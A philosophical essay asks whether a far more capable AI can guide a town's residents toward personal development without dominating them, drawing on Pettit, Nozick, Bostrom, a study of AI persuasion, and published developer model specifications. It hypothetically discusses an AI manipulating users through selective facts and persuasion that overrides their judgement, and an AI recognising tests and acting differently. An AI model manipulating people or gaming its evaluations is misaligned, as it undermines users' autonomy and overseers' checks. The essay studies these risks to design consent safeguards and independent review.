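Stopping development is sometimes harmless. Most adults have stopped improving at noughts and crosses because they already know how to force a draw. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if much more of life were like this. He imagines a "solved world" with mature technology, where people don't need to work, or even to exercise or study, since machines can produce the results of exercise and study directly.

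Technology could also prevent anyone in such a world from feeling bored. But Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having an uninteresting life, and considers whether the most interesting things might run out. People can discover the basic laws of physics only once, and someone who lived for thousands of years might use up the most important kinds of novelty available to a human being.

The level claim implies no loss if people have already reached the highest level open to them, and the correction claim implies none if they have no serious mistakes left to correct. If both conditions hold, only the process claim implies a loss. People may also have good reason to stop sooner. Suppose Nora's $n$th year of geology is worth $12/n$ units, so that her first year is worth 12, her second 6 and her third 4, while a year of cards is always worth 2. After six years, she would gain more from a year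 of cards than from another year of geology.

A critic of Bostrom's argument can deny that interesting problems will run out. Mathematicians can always pose new ones, and a new style of music gives composers new problems to solve. However, important problems could still run out, since later theorems may matter less than early ones.

A better objection is that what humanity already knows can still be new to a child. A girl who learns why mountains rise adds nothing to science, but she now understands something she didn't before. Both the process claim and the level claim count this as a gain. A solved world would therefore still leave each newborn plenty of room to develop, even if science had nothing left to discover.

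The 900 cannot use Bostrom's argument to justify stopping, because they still had much worth learning. They might believe they had run out of worthwhile things to learn, but even experts misjudge this. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the grand underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established, and within about 30 years physicists had developed relativity and quantum mechanics. A long search by capable people that found nothing important would be stronger evidence than the residents' own belief. But if everyone in the town had already stopped learning, nobody would be able to do that search, or to check the result if the AI did it for them.

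## Can a far stronger agent guide people without ruling them?

Even if the townspeople would lose something by no longer developing, not every way of preventing that loss is acceptable. Few people would object if the AI told Nora about a geology class, but most would object if it locked the card room until she enrolled.

### From supplying to restricting

We can rank the ways an AI might influence someone by how hard each makes it for that person to carry on as before. In 2007 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, proposed a similar "intervention ladder" for public health, on which a government needs a stronger justification for each higher rung. The table applies the idea to Nora, who would rather play cards than study.

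| Means | What the AI does | What Nora must do to go on playing cards |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying | Keeps a geology teacher in the town | Nothing |
| Informing | Mentions that the class meets on Tuesdays | Nothing |
| Advising | Explains why it thinks the class would suit her | Disagree |
| Persuading | Keeps arguing for the class | Resist the arguments or end the conversation |
| Rewarding | Pays her five tokens for each class | Give up the tokens |
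| Restricting | Closes the card room on Tuesdays | Find somewhere else to play |

This order is reasonable between people of similar ability. Rewards come above persuasion because they change what Nora gives up by choosing each option, which is why Waldron objected to subsidies. An argument leaves her options as they were.

A far more able adviser changes this order, because Nora could be freer with an AI that offered her money than with one that only talked to her. She knows what five tokens are worth to her and can turn them down. She is less able to defend herself against an AI that has talked to her every day for ten years and can predict which sentence will persuade her. It might steer her just by choosing which true facts to mention and when.

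A better place to draw the line between guiding and ruling is where the AI's success in persuading people stops depending on whether its advice is good. Suppose it recommends a course to 100 people. If 90 would enrol when the course suits them and 20 when it doesn't, their own judgement strongly affects what they do. If the figures are 90 and 85, the AI could get most of them to enrol whether or not the course suits them. It then controls them, even if it only ever recommends courses that suit them.

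People sometimes follow advice they can't check, such as a surgeon's, without being under the adviser's control. But a patient can get a second opinion, and other surgeons can expose one who lies. She doesn't need to judge the advice herself as long as someone independent can judge the adviser. It is not obvious who could judge an AI more able than everyone in the town.

### Pettit on kindly masters

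The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why this matters even if the AI never gives bad advice. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider that person's interests or opinions. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never gives a harsh order, the slave lives at his mercy and has reason to keep him in a good mood.

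Someone can therefore dominate people without interfering with them, as the kind master does. A tax collector does interfere, but he need not dominate taxpayers if they share control over the law he enforces. In his service conception of authority, Raz asks whether people would do better by obeying, while Pettit asks who could stop the party they obey.

The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold have a similar worry about machines that are morally better than people. Such machines might limit people's options so skilfully that nobody noticed, leaving people in "a well-curated moral zoo". Price and Vold don't object to every limit, since losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when societies abolished slavery. But they worry that people might give up their autonomy along with their vices.

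Matthew Kramer objects to Pettit with the example of a gentle giant who could easily subjugate his neighbours but has no wish to, and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the neighbours' freedom depends on how likely the giant is to interfere, so if he almost certainly won't, they have lost almost none of it. An AI that reliably left people alone would seem to be like this giant.

But the AI is reliable only in doing what its designers built it to do. If the designers can change its instructions, an AI that obeys them gives them the giant's power, and the townspeople depend on the designers' goodwill. Kramer's own measure is also less reassuring over a lifetime. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody turns the AI against the town, the chance that this happens within 50 years is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Someone who accepts Kramer's account of freedom therefore still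 has good reason to want limits that do not depend on anyone's goodwill.

Making the instructions permanent would stop the designers from abusing them, but it would also stop anyone from correcting a mistake. Pettit's solution is to give the people affected shared control, through rules they can contest and change. In the town, residents could then order the AI to stop advising them, and somebody other than the AI could check that it had obeyed.

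### Guidance that people ask for

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in their own names, try to keep that control with the individual. They describe consented guidance, in which the AI holds a user to her own higher goals at her request. They compare this to hiring a doctor or lawyer, whose knowledge guides the client while the client keeps the final choice, and call it "scaffolded autonomy".

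Such an AI would remember a person's projects over months and give them priority over passing impulses. If one of the 100 had asked for help learning the cello, it might remind her of the cello when she proposed a fourth evening of television. Laukkonen and colleagues would count its help as successful if she completed a task and became better able to do the next one without it. They also want it to show uncertainty, because people may come to treat a system that always seems certain as an authority.

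They ask when an AI may resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, but they do not settle the question. The user's consent can settle some cases. If the cellist told the AI to argue with her whenever she tried to skip practice, it may argue. If she only asked it to find her a teacher, it does not have that permission, even if it is right that she would later be glad it had argued.

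She could also ask for more than argument. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. In Pettit's example, you give me the key to your drinks cupboard and tell me to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If you ask for a drink tonight and I refuse, I interfere with you but don't dominate you, because I am acting on your terms and you can end the arrangement tomorrow.

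Self-binding is harder to defend when a person's values change. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he does ask, because he has changed his mind and not because he is drunk or tempted. His wife has to decide whether he can release her from a promise she made to his younger self.

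An AI would face the same problem if Nora bound herself to study geology for ten years and wanted to stop after three. A notice period, such as having to repeat her request after a month, helps to separate a settled decision from a passing urge. The AI must not spend that month talking her out of it, unless she agreed to that as well. If she had no way out, her goals at 30 would override her wishes at 33, and it is hard to see why her younger self should have that much authority over her older self.

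Guidance on these terms passes the paternalism test, because the AI ranks a person's activities by a standard she has given it and can take back. It does much worse on the stagnation test, because the 900 have not asked for guidance, and if the 100 stopped asking, the AI would have nobody to guide.

A defender can reply that the AI may invite people to ask for guidance. It could explain the service once to every adult and repeat the offer every few years, giving no guidance unless someone accepts. Some of the 900 may have ambitions that nobody has asked them about. They might also see a neighbour who accepted guidance give a good concert, and want to do the same. Guidance could therefore spread well beyond the first 100, though it might not. Someone with no further ambition can still turn down every invitation, and the AI must then either leave her alone or impose a goal.

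The town could also consent as a whole by voting to have the AI promote development. The vote would settle how to spend shared resources, but it would not mean that each resident had asked for guidance. A card player who voted against it would still be living under goals that other people set for him.

### When the adviser can produce the consent

The invitation creates a problem, because an AI trying to get more people to accept it could be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

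In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, usually for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI whose task was to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. Persuaders who were ordinary members of the public could earn a £10 bonus, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them.

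| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
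| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't clearly make them more persuasive. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. Suppose 600 of the town's residents oppose a plan for compulsory guidance and 400 support it. If the 48% figure held there, one AI conversation with each opponent could win over 288 of them. The plan would then have 688 supporters, assuming none of the original 400 changed their minds.

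In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

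Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). This is worrying if an adviser goes from guiding people to controlling them once its success no longer depends on whether its advice is good. However, false claims were not randomly assigned, so the study doesn't prove that a dishonest AI would persuade people as well as an honest one.

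The experiments also concerned policies that participants may have thought little about. Nora knows a lot about her own evenings and may be much harder to persuade about them. But she would be talking to an AI that knew her well, while the participants were talking to a stranger.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who responded from the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

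This suggests a way to make consent more trustworthy. If Nora accepts guidance straight after the AI recommends it, the conversation may have strongly influenced her answer. Her answer is probably more her own if she repeats it six months later and the AI hasn't raised the subject in between. But an AI that provides for the whole town would normally keep talking to her, and the study didn't test whether repeated conversations make the effect last. The rule would therefore have to require a delay during which the AI stays silent on the subject.

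### Nozick's choice among communities

Nozick proposed a different way to accommodate people who disagree about the good life. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he argues that no single community could be best for everyone. His utopia is a framework in which people form communities around their own ideals. They may leave a community, but may not impose its ideals on outsiders. A central authority would settle disputes between communities and protect people's right to leave.

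The communities themselves don't have to be liberal. The town could split into a village for card players, one for musicians, and one whose members all agree that the AI may push them towards demanding pursuits. The AI would steer people only in the third village, and only because they had joined it. Nozick expected people to try out communities, abandon the bad ones and copy what worked, so the framework might lead to good ways of living that no designer would have thought of.

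He derived the idea from a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, but everyone in it can do the same and leave for a world of their own. You could keep people only by offering them at least as much as they could get elsewhere. Other worlds would compete for anyone who would improve them, so nobody could exploit such a person for long.

Nozick acknowledged that moving between real communities is burdensome. Suppose Nora joins the demanding village and comes to dislike it, but leaving would lower her satisfaction by a total of 12 points because she would lose a house and neighbours she is fond of. If she expects to live there for six more years, the AI can make her life up to two points a year worse than it would be elsewhere before she has reason to go. The more members would lose by leaving, the more a community can steer them against their wishes without giving them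 reason to leave.

An AI could make leaving easier for her by building her an identical house in the card village and moving her belongings overnight. It can't move her friends unless they want to come. With their permission, it could tell her if several of them were also thinking of leaving, since a group that moves together loses less. These steps could greatly reduce the problem, but the people with the closest ties would still find it hardest to leave.

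Competition between communities protects people in Nozick's thought experiment, but it may be weaker in the town. Communities compete for members who can contribute something. If the AI supplies nearly everything, a newcomer may have little to offer except her company, and some villages might not want her. The framework would then have to guarantee her a place somewhere as well as a right to leave.

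It would also matter who ran the framework. If one AI provides for every village, residents can leave a village but not the AI. Laukkonen and colleagues propose that many organisations build their own rules on top of various underlying models, so that a group could copy a system, change its values and run it independently. This would protect people much better than a choice of villages that all depend on one AI. But a company that controlled the most capable underlying model could still withdraw it from communities it disliked, and in Pettit's terms the company would dominate those communities even if it never used that power.

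Children complicate the proposal further, because they don't choose where they grow up. Nozick accepted that they should somehow learn about the alternatives, although their parents' community might object. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a parent could buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity. The parent would then choose which ideal the child is taught, and the tutor teaching it may be more persuasive than any adult the child knows.

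The best reply is to make the framework responsible for her ability to leave. It could have every child spend some months learning in other communities and guarantee every 18-year-old a place elsewhere. This would be an imposition on parents who wanted to shield their children from other ways of living. The framework can't leave communities completely free in how they raise children and also ensure that those children can choose for themselves.

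Nozick's framework does better on the paternalism test than an AI that steers everyone, at least for adults who can really leave. It also does better on the stagnation test than a single town that serves requests. If the card village loses its last cellist, someone there can still hear one in the music village and take up the instrument. But nothing in the framework keeps the music village going if all its members move to the card village.

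### What developers tell their assistants to do

AI companies already have to decide how far an assistant should look after people who have asked only for an answer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its assistant to have, says that Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and respect her right to make decisions about her own life. It allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, Claude should help a user learn programming if she wants to learn, but doesn't have to teach someone who just needs a working program.

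Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid sycophancy, which it describes as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's two lead authors, says that telling people something hard to hear can be a form of care. She adds that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic".

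OpenAI's equivalent document for its GPT models is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, the revision organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI describes part of the update as clearer explanations of existing principles, so the main rules of earlier editions probably remain in some form.

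Several of those rules concern dependence and autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes a section added in October 2025 to discourage language that could contribute to "isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant". It also mentions a "No other objectives" section and a principle that an AI agent should act only within a scope its user has agreed to. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* treats benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already ruled out sycophancy. On the day of the latest revision, OpenAI announced a change to make GPT-6 less flattering for ChatGPT users on the free and Go plans, but it did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans.

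Anthropic's rules give the model more responsibility than OpenAI's for judging a person's long-term good, although they tie that judgement to what she would endorse on reflection, and so to her idealised preferences. OpenAI's rules start with what people intend and restrict the goals a model may add, although "care" gives the model some reason to look beyond the request. If Nora had once mentioned geology and now asked for a year of card evenings, either assistant might reasonably remind her of geology and then book the card evenings. Neither company asks its assistant to develop adults who are content and don't want such help.

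Both companies treat young users differently from adults. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) bases its rules for users aged 13 to 17 on their different developmental needs. The rules prioritize preventing harm and encourage teenagers to involve parents and other trusted adults. This protection is sensible, but it doesn't help a teenager whose parents limit what she can learn.

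 Anthropic avoids much of the problem by requiring people who use its own Claude apps to be at least 18.

Pettit would still object that each company can rewrite its own document. OpenAI's notes record five updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and October 2026. The public has some influence. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of the document where their views differed from its policy. But OpenAI rejected some proposals, so it kept the final say. Users who dislike the result can switch to a competitor, which protects them as long as good competitors exist.

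Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. These tests can show whether a model obeys its developer, but a model could pass them all and still have more influence over its users than they agreed to.

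### How to check that guidance stays within consent

People's satisfaction would be poor evidence that an AI had guided them without ruling them, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to some conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. A better test would be whether people would still have consented if the AI had argued the other way.

Suppose 200 adults in the town are considering guidance. Researchers randomly assign 100 to hear the AI's best case for it and 100 to hear its best case against. If 70 of the first group and 30 of the second sign up, the AI's choice of side makes a difference of 40 percentage points, and researchers can infer little from a signature about what the person wanted beforehand. If 52 and 48 sign up, the adults are mostly deciding for themselves. The researchers could have the AI avoid the subject for six months, ask everyone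 again, and let guidance begin only for those who still want it.

Before the arrangement began, each person would write down her goals, what the AI may do to promote them, and how she can end the arrangement. Independent reviewers could then compare what the AI did with what she had authorised. If she had allowed only reminders to practise the cello and the AI had started recruiting her friends to help, it would have exceeded her consent, even if she now played well.

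The reviewers should also test whether people can still turn down bad advice. With participants' permission, they could have the AI occasionally recommend something harmless that conflicts with a person's written goals, such as a fishing trip on the evening of their orchestra rehearsal. If people accepted these suggestions nearly as often as the good ones, the AI would be controlling them, whatever they had signed. The reviewers would have to design the test without the AI's help, because otherwise it could recognise the test and behave differently.

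Finally, we would need to see some people leave. If nobody ever cancelled, the guidance might be excellent, or people might no longer feel able to do without it. Researchers could find out which by pausing the guidance for a randomly chosen group for several months and then asking whether they wanted it back. They could also check whether those people had become more able to pursue their goals alone, which is the standard Laukkonen and colleagues propose.

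These checks would work best for adults who had formed their goals before they started using the AI. Someone who had talked to it since she was four would have no earlier view to compare with her present one. Researchers could compare her with people who grew up with a different AI, or with none, but that would show only how such an upbringing affects people on average, not which of her own ambitions she would have had without the AI.
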